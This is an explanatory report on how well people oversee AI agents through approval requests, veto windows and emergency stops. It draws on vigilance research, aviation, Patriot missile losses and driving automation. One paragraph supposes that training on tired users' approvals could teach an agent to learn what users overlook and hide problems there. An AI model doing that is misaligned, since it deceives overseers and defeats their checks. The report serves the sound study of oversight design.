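Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Psychologists have studied similar declines since the 1940s, mostly in people who watch radar screens, search X-ray images or supervise automated machinery. Their work suggests several reasons an approver's attention might fail, but little of it involves AI agents, and some of it is about watching a system rather than approving its actions.

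### Watching for a signal

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why British radar operators on aircraft were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory task he designed to imitate the radar. People watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and reported the occasional double jump. Over a two-hour watch, their accuracy fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more gradually after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

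*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth could reduce or even eliminate the decline in people's vigilance over time with a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. People may become worse at telling a signal from a non-signal, become more reluctant to report a signal when unsure, or stop looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute to two experiments published in 1963. Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report signals, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that people became less able to detect them.

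In approvals, reporting a signal means refusing a request. A finance manager who has grown reluctant to refuse will stop fewer harmful payments late in the day, but also fewer harmless ones, so the drop in false stops could look like an improvement. A manager who can no longer tell harmful payments from harmless ones might refuse just as often but refuse the wrong ones. Anthropic published only how often its testers refused dangerous commands, so its figures can't separate reluctance to refuse from a reduced ability to recognize danger.

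Mackworth's task is closest to the job of someone "on the loop", who watches an agent's activity log or a queue of veto windows and can miss a brief warning. But an approval request stays on the screen until somebody answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between vigilance experiments, which use brief signals, and medical screening, where the image remains until the expert moves on. An approver can still misjudge a request, but Mackworth's half-hour figure shouldn't be read as a limit on how long someone can approve requests well.

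### Looking for something rare

People also miss rare targets when they can look for as long as they like. In a visual search task run by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the displays did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

One explanation is that people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes how they answer faster but inspect less of the display. It also cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists never looked directly at the area around the cancer in more than a third of the cases they missed.

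Training doesn't remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists trained radiologists and airport security staff among the people affected. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Those are the worst figures, and the rarity of targets is only one reason these jobs are hard.

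This is the classic finding most relevant to an approval gate, because the person decides when to move on and nearly everything they see is harmless. It probably matters more for a 200-line script than for a payment request with three fields. A reviewer has to choose how much of the script to read, much as a radiologist chooses how long to search an image, while the payment request leaves little to search.

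A safer agent makes harmful requests less often, so its approver may catch a smaller share of them. The safer agent is still the better choice, because fewer harmful requests should get past the approver in total. By Wolfe and colleagues' figures, people searching 1,000 displays would miss 35 of 500 targets at the higher frequency and 3 of 10 at the lower one.

### Trusting a system that usually works

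Complacency means failing to check automation that has been reliable so far. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They missed more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring the system was their only task, they had little trouble noticing its failures.

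So complacency depends partly on what else a person has to do. The experiment involved watching, but people who approve requests face the same pressure, because a developer or finance manager usually has other work to finish.

AI agents can also sway experts who take an active part in the work. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with a coding agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

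Neither option was wrong, so the 86% doesn't measure how many errors the specialists would have caught. The study also didn't test whether people defer more as requests accumulate. But when an expert signs off, the company may be getting much less independent judgement than it counts on.

People can also start to ignore approval requests, as they do alarms, because nearly all of them turn out to be unnecessary. Doctors override most of the drug-safety warnings from hospital prescribing software, for example. That high override rate is as hard to interpret as Claude Code's 97% approval rate, since a doctor may rightly dismiss a warning that doesn't matter for a particular patient. A 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues, which Mitchell and colleagues cite, offers more direct evidence of fatigue. It found that clinicians became less likely to accept alerts as they received more of them, especially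 repeated ones. An agent that asks about the same kind of command all afternoon could plausibly have the same effect.

### Losing track and losing skill

To judge one step, an approver often needs to know what came before it. Situation awareness means perceiving and understanding what is going on in a task, and Endsley and Kiris (1995) showed how automation can weaken it. In their experiment, people made navigation decisions with help from a computer system, which then failed. Those with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the loss to a shift from taking part in the work to passively receiving information about it.

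The experiment tested how well people take over, which is closer to supervising than to approving. Approvers may have a milder form of the problem. By the fortieth request, the finance manager may no longer remember why the agent is editing supplier records, even if each edit looks reasonable.

Some evidence of this comes from developers who oversee coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu in which these developers became "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review. Experienced developers also relied on shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. The study describes how developers work, but it doesn't measure how many harmful actions they miss as a result.

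Skill can fade too, over months or years. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator becomes to step in when it fails. A finance manager who used to process invoices by hand might notice that a supplier's new account is in an unlikely country. A successor who has only approved the agent's work might miss it, even after a half-hour break.

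Bainbridge was writing about older kinds of automation. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 observational study that raised the possibility of skill loss among doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. The AI helped doctors spot growths and did not act on its own, so the study is only indirect evidence about agents.

### When more requests let more danger through

Turan modelled a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate. After *n* requests, a reviewer with capacity *C* catches a harmful action with probability:

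*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

The reviewer makes no mistakes on the first *C* requests, where *C* is their capacity. Each further request lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the catch rate is 50% at request 50 and 20% from request 65 onwards.

Suppose the payments agent takes 100 actions in a day, including 10 harmful ones spread evenly among them. If the finance manager reviews all 100, they catch about 56% of the harmful ones on average and miss between four and five.

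Now suppose software sends the manager only the 40 riskiest-looking actions, and these include 8 of the 10 harmful ones. The average catch rate rises to 94%, so the manager stops about 7.5 of the 8. About 2.5 harmful actions get through, including the two that the software didn't send. The manager stops more harmful actions with the shorter queue than with the longer one as long as the shorter queue includes at least six of the ten.

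Turan applied the model to the 125 coding actions from the earlier tests, 83 of which needed approval or blocking. The table compares sending all of them for approval with sending only the share that let the least danger through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
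| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan's earlier calculation had favoured asking about almost every action, but it assumed a reviewer who never tired.

Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people. In the model, reviewers don't recover after a break, and a rested reviewer makes no mistakes, whereas Anthropic's testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. The benefit of selective review depends heavily on how accurate the reviewer is when rested. If the manager catches 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, reviewing all 100 actions stops about 1.1 of the 10 harmful ones and reviewing the selected 40 stops about 1.4, so nearly nine get through either way.

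However, the model leaves out how the rarity of harmful requests affects attention. In the example, the selection raises the harmful share of requests from 10% to 20%, which might make the manager more alert.

If each approval request reduces the scrutiny that later ones receive, a pointless request makes the next harmful one easier to miss. This is a reason to leave out plainly harmless requests even if Turan's exact numbers are wrong. It is harder to say how many doubtful actions should run without review, because that depends on how quickly scrutiny falls. Anthropic's early and late catch rates give a rough idea for coding agents, but the two rates come from different people and don't show what happens in between.

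### How users cut down the requests

In March 2026, Anthropic described two ways Claude Code users can reduce the number of approval requests they receive. One is a sandbox, which is safe but needs configuring for each new capability. The other is a setting that turns off all permission requests, which takes far less effort but is unsafe in most situations.

Many users write standing rules instead of approving every request. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some terminal commands run without asking, according to Anthropic. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

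Some of these rules allow much more than they appear to. Anthropic reports that 5% of users have a rule allowing any terminal command, and another 43% have one allowing any program run through a tool such as Python. The second kind is nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, so either nearly half or about a quarter of all users have a rule this broad.

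Most users have also bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" at some point, and fatigue is probably one reason. Anthropic says Gusto, a payroll company, adopted its automated reviewer because permission fatigue was pushing engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. But some users may have turned off the checks in a disposable test environment, where doing so is reasonable.

These settings reduce the reviewer's load more crudely than Turan's model, which keeps the actions that look riskiest for the reviewer. A user who clicks "don't ask again" turns off whichever request has become annoying, and frequent requests aren't always safe.

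Supervision also changes as users gain experience. New Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Yet experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions, according to Anthropic's February 2026 study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

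Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, and it suggests that experienced users haven't simply stopped paying attention. But new users have less need to interrupt, because someone who approves every action can just refuse a bad one. An agent that doesn't stop for approval may also work longer in each turn, leaving more time for an interruption. The product's default settings also explain part of the rise in automatic approval.

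Whatever the reason, these users now monitor the agent instead of approving each action. Mackworth's findings apply more to them, and they can prevent harm only if they notice a bad action before it finishes.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues combine much of this research into the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Good oversight takes attention, an understanding of the situation, critical judgement and task expertise. They argue that extended use of AI weakens all of these, leaving people least prepared for the rare and unfamiliar failures where these abilities matter most.

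Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could make the problem worse, though they don't measure this effect. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond to them. If tired users approve confident, easy-to-skim summaries without checking them, training may reward the agent for producing more such summaries. An agent might also learn what users tend to overlook and hide problems there.

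Some direct evidence from work with agents supports the short-term part of their claim, including the lower catch rate late in Anthropic's sessions and developers' own reports of inattention. The evidence for lasting harm is less direct. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but those people were handing over work, not reviewing an agent's actions. Someone who reviews invoices all day might keep or even improve the relevant skills by checking each one carefully, but probably not by only clicking "approve".

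Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. These problems make the user's job harder, but practice could still help. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, experience with agents had no detectable benefit, but participants improved after feedback on their earlier solutions.

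They also doubt that better explanations alone would solve the problem, because a tired person may not read them closely and may trust the agent more just because it gave an explanation. An experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gives this some support, since people who used the improved display were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

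## How does time pressure limit what approval can do?

Even a rested reviewer who knows the subject well can answer too late. Approval prevents harm only if someone can notice the request, understand it, decide, and carry out the decision before the harm becomes irreversible:

notice + understand + decide + carry out < time until the harm is irreversible

Suppose the payments agent holds each payment to a new bank account for a day, and a second agent guards the company's network and can propose disconnecting a computer an intruder has entered. The table compares these cases with an incoming missile. The times are invented, except for the missile's deadline, which is roughly what a US air-defence crew had in 2003.

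| | Payment held for a day | Intruder moving through a network | Incoming missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 hours | 8 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Understand | 20 minutes, including a call to the supplier | 12 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Decide | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Carry out | 1 minute | 1 minute | 5 seconds |
| **Total** | 3 hours 22 minutes | 23 minutes | 55 seconds |
| **Deadline** | 24 hours | 20 minutes | 60 seconds |

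The finance manager can take a long lunch and still respond with more than 20 hours to spare, but the network engineer misses the deadline by three minutes. An alert that rings the engineer's phone could save most of the eight minutes that passed before anyone noticed, which would help more than deciding faster.

The missile crew meets its deadline but has only 40 seconds to work out what is on the radar screen. A decision made that quickly can be little better than a guess. Time spent understanding the situation is also the easiest to cut, because a log records when someone clicked "approve" but not how much they had checked.

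### Consent and veto

An approval gate blocks an action until a reviewer consents, while a veto window lets the action proceed unless a reviewer objects before the window closes. The two rules give the same result whenever the reviewer answers in time, so the choice between them matters only for requests that nobody answers.

Suppose a reviewer answers 80% of requests within ten minutes, catches half of the harmful actions and stops 1% of the harmless ones. The company can do any of three things with the remaining requests:

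| After ten minutes without an answer | Harmful actions that run | Harmless actions that run |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed (a veto window) | 60% | 99% |
| Refuse (consent with a time limit) | 40% | 79% |
| Hold (consent without a time limit) | 50% | 99%, a fifth of them late |

Letting unanswered requests proceed allows 20 percentage points more of both kinds of action than refusing them, because nobody answered 20% of requests. Holding them gives the reviewer a chance to judge every request, but only if the work can wait and the reviewer checks late requests as carefully as the others.

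### Pilots who had to consent

Aviation researchers use the term "management by consent" for automation that proposes an action and waits for the operator to agree. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested how well it works with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic controllers. Every descent contained a different conflict that should have made the pilot refuse or step in.

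The conflicts were of two kinds, which *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) had defined. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong, for example because it orders a descent to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out the clearance in a way the pilot doesn't expect or want.

Pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, which they were most likely to miss when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute the misses partly to poor feedback from the automation and partly to the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do.

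When a pilot changes the landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits entered for the approach. Pilots often don't notice, according to Olson (2001) in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, because they check only whether the automation did what they asked. A finance manager could make the same mistake with an agent that corrects a supplier's address and changes the bank account in the same step. A hurried manager might confirm that the address is right and not check the account.

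Olson also reviews research showing that people in a hurry use less of the available information or consider it less thoroughly, give more weight to the sources they think most important, and tend to stick with one strategy. One of his examples is the 1995 crash near Cali, where the crew had accepted an unexpected straight-in approach and had little time to prepare. They entered "R" for a beacon called Rozo, but the computer selected a different beacon and turned the aircraft almost completely around. The crew took nearly a minute to realise they were flying the wrong way, towards mountains.

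*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) also found that pilots detected fewer conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation. The second result is surprising because wary pilots might be expected to check more. Perhaps pilots who distrust automation know less about how it behaves, but the finding doesn't establish that.

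The experiment may flatter management by consent, since every descent contained a conflict and real ones are much rarer.

### One reviewer and a queue

A request can also use up most of its time before anyone opens it. Suppose one reviewer handles an average of 30 requests an hour, or two minutes each. If λ requests arrive per hour, and λ is below 30, a standard queueing model gives these results:

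- Average time to a decision, in minutes: 60 / (30 − λ)
- Share of requests that take longer than *t* minutes: *e*^(−(30 − λ)*t*/60)

| Requests per hour | Average time to a decision | Share taking over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 minutes | 19% |
| 25 | 12 minutes | 43% |
| 28 | 30 minutes | 72% |
| 29 | 60 minutes | 85% |

These times include the two minutes of handling. At 28 requests an hour the reviewer is busy 93% of the time, which leaves almost no time to clear the backlog after several requests arrive together. At 30 or more requests an hour, the queue keeps growing.

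The model assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, that handling times follow an exponential distribution (most are short and a few are very long), and that the reviewer takes requests in order without breaks. If every request took exactly two minutes instead, the average wait at 28 requests an hour would fall from 30 minutes to 16. But agents often send requests in bursts, for example when a monthly payment run starts, which makes waits longer.

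A 10-minute veto window would offer little protection at 28 requests an hour. If the reviewer worked through every request in order, 72% of the actions would run before the reviewer made a decision on them. Skipping expired requests would leave more time for the rest, but the skipped actions would already have run without review.

The most useful fix is often to send fewer requests. Cutting them from 28 to 20 an hour reduces the average time to an answer from 30 minutes to 6. Adding a second reviewer to the same queue instead would reduce it to about 2.6 minutes. A company with only one reviewer can still put urgent requests first. If two of the 28 hourly requests are urgent and the reviewer always takes those next, the urgent requests wait an average of about two minutes for review to start and are answered after about four.

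The reviewer could also spend one minute on each request instead of two, which would cut the average response time to about 1.9 minutes. This would cost nothing and give the shortest response time of all the solutions, but it would halve the time available for checking, when the long queue may already have tired the reviewer.

### What to do when nobody answers

The right default depends on whether there is a safe holding state, a condition in which the system can wait for a decision without causing harm. An unpaid invoice can usually wait until its due date, but an aircraft in flight can't stop while the crew decides what to do.

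When waiting is safe, holding an action is usually better than proceeding without approval. But a request shouldn't stay open forever. If the manager approves a payment three weeks late, someone may already have paid the invoice by hand. Automatically refusing requests after a time limit makes the agent ask again with current information. It also suits actions that can easily wait a day, such as deleting a folder.

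A lack of response from people is sometimes a reason for a system to act. Inagaki (2018), in the lecture *何のための自動運転？ 誰のための自動運転？* ("Automated driving: for what, and for whom?"), describes a system that detects a sudden loss of cabin pressure in an aircraft. It alerts the crew, starts a countdown, and begins an emergency descent if nobody cancels in time. A crew short of oxygen may be unable to answer, so waiting for their consent could kill everyone on board.

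The same lecture shows that switching off isn't always a safe default. If an automated car asks the driver to take over, gets no response, and turns its driving system off after a fixed time, nobody is in control. Inagaki prefers a system that keeps control until the driver has taken over, and brings the car to a low-risk condition if the driver doesn't. Similarly, stopping an AI agent halfway through moving a database could leave customers with neither the old system nor the new one.

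When an alert flags a process involving OpenAI's internal models, the company halts it unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* also describes a run that stops unless staff clear the flag in time. Stopping by default makes sense for research, where an unnecessary stop mostly wastes computing time. But if a process keeps running while staff investigate, it could do a lot in half an hour.

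OpenAI also has a monitor for long sessions that pauses the work before alerting the user, who can let it continue if the alarm was false. Pausing first is safer if the task can tolerate it, because a slow response from the user doesn't give the model more time to do harm.

The network agent can't safely do nothing, because the intruder keeps moving. But it can create a holding state by disconnecting the affected laptop, which takes seconds and can be reversed later. If disconnecting the laptop contains the intruder, the engineer's 23 minutes are no longer too long to wait. The agent can still ask before shutting down the payments server, which is a much bigger step.

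### Should the machine have the last word in an emergency?

Inagaki's case for machine authority starts from the fact that a person may not answer in time, or at all. He gives the example of the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects another aircraft on a dangerous path and tells the pilots to climb or descend. He places it at level 4 of the ten-level scale because it recommends a manoeuvre and the pilots decide whether to fly it. He also imagines a level 5 version that would ask the pilots for permission and then fly the manoeuvre itself.

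Asking the pilots for permission would use up part of the few seconds available. If they were confused or busy, the aircraft would continue towards a collision. Inagaki therefore accepts that the machine should sometimes act without waiting for permission, as the ground-avoidance system on combat aircraft does.

A collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 supports his argument. The crew of a Russian airliner received a TCAS instruction to climb but followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The crew of the other aircraft also descended, following their own TCAS. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, so in practice pilots have little freedom to refuse. Some Airbus aircraft can fly the manoeuvre on autopilot, though the pilots can disconnect it.

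The main objection, which Olson gives, is that a machine that can overrule pilots takes away their authority over the flight while they remain legally and morally responsible for it. Designers can't foresee every situation in which the machine will be wrong. In 1994 the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally selected a mode that made the autopilot try to climb away. The pilots pushed the nose down to land, but the design at the time didn't let them overpower the autopilot that way. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

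Olson's other example, the 1988 crash of an Airbus A320 at a French air display, is weaker. He blames flight limits that the pilot could not override, but French investigators blamed the crew more, for flying too low and too slowly and adding power too late.

The Nagoya crash is a strong argument against a machine that resists correction, but a machine can act first and still let people override it, as the Airbus autopilot that flies the avoidance manoeuvre does. Overriding still takes time, and a pilot who has three seconds to judge a sudden climb may not be able to do it well. Olson also cites a survey in which more than three-quarters of the problems pilots reported with overriding automation came from the difficulty of reprogramming it, not from trouble taking manual control. An agent's "cancel" button therefore needs to work without new instructions.

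The argument for machine authority is strongest when the machine's judgement is reliable and its action leads to a safer state. Japan's ATS-P train protection system, another of Inagaki's examples, brakes automatically if a train exceeds the permitted speed while approaching a stop signal. If it brakes unnecessarily, passengers are usually just late, which is far less serious than launching a missile on a false alarm.

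### The Patriot losses of 2003

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the official inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft didn't answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because a power failure had disabled its identification equipment without the crew knowing.

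The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew couldn't know that, and waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real missile.

The crew also lacked information that might have made the minute more useful, and extra time alone would not have supplied it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through another battery and couldn't see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. They hadn't loaded the codes for one of the identification systems that coalition aircraft used.

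The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the existing rules and fired in "perceived self-defense". The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but criticised the rules as too weak to protect friendly aircraft. The computer's criteria for recognising a missile were also too broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of focusing on the known threat from Iraq.

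A Patriot unit also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. These were two of the 11 engagements (18%) by US Patriot units in the war, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report. In the other nine, the units successfully engaged ballistic missiles.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's way of operating was poorly suited to the Iraq war. The system was largely automatic, which suited defence against heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq there were about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights per engagement. At that ratio, many of the alarms from even a very accurate classifier can be false. If it misread one flight in 10,000, it would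 create about four false targets alongside the nine real ones.

The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley supports this but shows why adding a person isn't enough. Earlier tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators' training relied on rote drills and didn't cover this. If the person who must approve a launch has learned to trust the computer and has no other source of information, they will probably repeat its mistake.

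### Deciding before the emergency

When there's no time for informed approval, a company can set a standing rule beforehand for which actions the agent may take and within what limits. People can then debate the rule, test it against past incidents and ask what could go wrong. This is similar to the advance approval of autonomous weapons under the US directive.

For the network agent, the company might set limits like these:

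- The agent may disconnect up to three laptops an hour without asking, and must tell the engineer each time.
- It must ask before disconnecting a server.
- It may never delete logs, because investigators will need them.
- The permission expires after three months unless someone renews it.

The cap matters because an attacker could set off false alarms to make the agent cut off the whole office. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by staff at the company SuperAgentX AI, describes a policy engine that could enforce such rules. The engine can attach obligations to an action, such as notifying someone, keeping an audit record or getting human approval.

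The Patriot losses show how this approach can fail. People had set the classification criteria and rules of engagement in advance, without a one-minute deadline, and still made them too broad. A bad rule can do more harm than a bad individual approval because it applies every time its conditions are met. Rules also need revision when circumstances change, as they did when Patriot, built for heavy missile attacks, operated among thousands of friendly flights.

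Arrangements made in advance can also remove the need for some rushed decisions. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, to give a crew another way to recognise them. Similarly, a company might keep a list of bank accounts it has already checked by phone. Payments to those accounts need little scrutiny, which leaves the manager more time for other payments.

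### Stopping quickly

Being able to stop an agent quickly helps when approval comes too late or the reviewer makes a mistake. The safeguards OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026 include a central system for tracking and stopping models across its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. Model output also stops if the control system goes down.

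The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the time budget, which is carrying out the decision. Someone or something first has to notice the problem and decide to intervene. If staff took the full 30 minutes to examine an alert, that would be about 50 times as long as the stop, so an even faster stop would hardly reduce the total.

The harm an agent can do in 35 seconds also varies widely. An agent that trashes one email per second would trash 35 more, which the user could restore. A single bank transfer might take less than a second and be impossible to reverse. Stopping an agent quickly therefore works best against harm that builds up over many actions, as in Yue's inbox, while a transfer to a new account still needs approval before it starts.

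## What do the driving automation levels define, and how well do drivers fill their role?

Like the Patriot crews, the driver of an automated car may have only seconds to judge a situation that a machine was handling. Engineers and regulators describe the driver's role using six levels, numbered 0 to 5, from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. SAE, an association of engineers in the car, truck and aerospace industries, published the first edition in 2014 and the current one in April 2021. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a catalogue entry from DIN, Germany's standards institute.

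### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

J3016 defines the dynamic driving task as the moment-to-moment work of driving. This includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to events, but not choosing the destination or when to leave. The operational design domain is the set of conditions the maker designed a system for, such as slow motorway traffic in fair weather.

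The fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves those conditions. A person responsible for the fallback can either continue driving or bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop, ideally away from traffic. A system responsible for the fallback has to reach that condition by itself.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
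| 0. No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1. Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2. Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3. Conditional | System | System | A user ready to take over | Limited |
| 4. High | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5. Full | System | System | System | Any that a typical driver could manage |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is Level 1. Combined with a feature that steers along the lane, it becomes Level 2. A Level 3 feature might drive in motorway traffic jams and ask the user to take over when the traffic clears. Waymo's driverless taxis are the usual example of Level 4, and Božović (2026) uses them in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count towards any level because it acts only for a moment.

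The person stops driving at Level 3 but remains the backup. At Level 4 they are just a passenger.

### A label that the maker chooses

Each level describes a feature, so one car can have features at several levels. In SAE International's example, a car offers Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. The level in use at any moment depends on which feature is on.

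The maker assigns a feature's level according to what it designed the feature to do. SAE considers it impossible to specify tests that would determine the level. A feature designed for Level 5 stays at Level 5 even if it comes to a road it can't handle. A Level 3 user who falls asleep is still the "fallback-ready user", because the definitions describe the role the maker intends for the user, whether or not the user fills it.

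SAE calls the levels nominal, meaning that the numbers are only names and a higher one doesn't indicate a better or more advanced system. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 car that drives on open roads in bad weather is much harder to engineer. SAE also states that J3016 "imposes no requirements", so falling short of Level 4 doesn't by itself make a feature unsafe or noncompliant.

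### Two jobs that depend on attention

At Level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, but it can't recognise everything on the road, so the driver must supervise constantly and correct it immediately when it misses something.

At Level 3 the user may look away but has to respond when the system issues a "request to intervene". SAE calls this being receptive and compares it to noticing a fire alarm without having watched it. The system must keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. The user also has to notice obvious faults that the system may not report, such as a burst tyre.

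The two jobs can look much the same from the driver's seat, since the car steers itself in both. Auto Innovators (2022), the US carmakers' association, wrote to SAE about "persistent confusion" among consumers and policymakers over the difference, especially over what the person in the driver's seat is responsible for. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey, taken before the first Level 3 car went on sale in Europe, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. Newer Level 2 systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel may make the difference even harder to see.

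### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier movements. It wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left it recognised an emergency, but Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The safety driver got an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving.

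Uber relied on the safety driver to step in, but the driver was looking at a phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB gave this distraction as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Its managers could review video of the drivers recorded inside the cars, but they rarely did.

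The safety driver had the same job as a Level 2 driver, to watch the road the whole time. But Uber was developing a car to drive without a human driver, and under J3016 a test car keeps the level its maker is designing for. SAE International rejects calling a Level 4 feature Level 2 just because a test driver has to supervise it. The car's level would therefore not have shown how much depended on the safety driver.

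### How quickly do drivers take over?

The Tempe driver had almost no warning, but a Level 3 user should get several seconds. Researchers have run many experiments on how people use that time.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time here runs from the request to take over, or from the event on the road that calls for action, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The studies reported 520 average times for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

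The table shows how much the average changed when researchers varied one condition within a study. Each of the last three rows is based on five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
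| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Sound instead of a purely visual request | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds slower |

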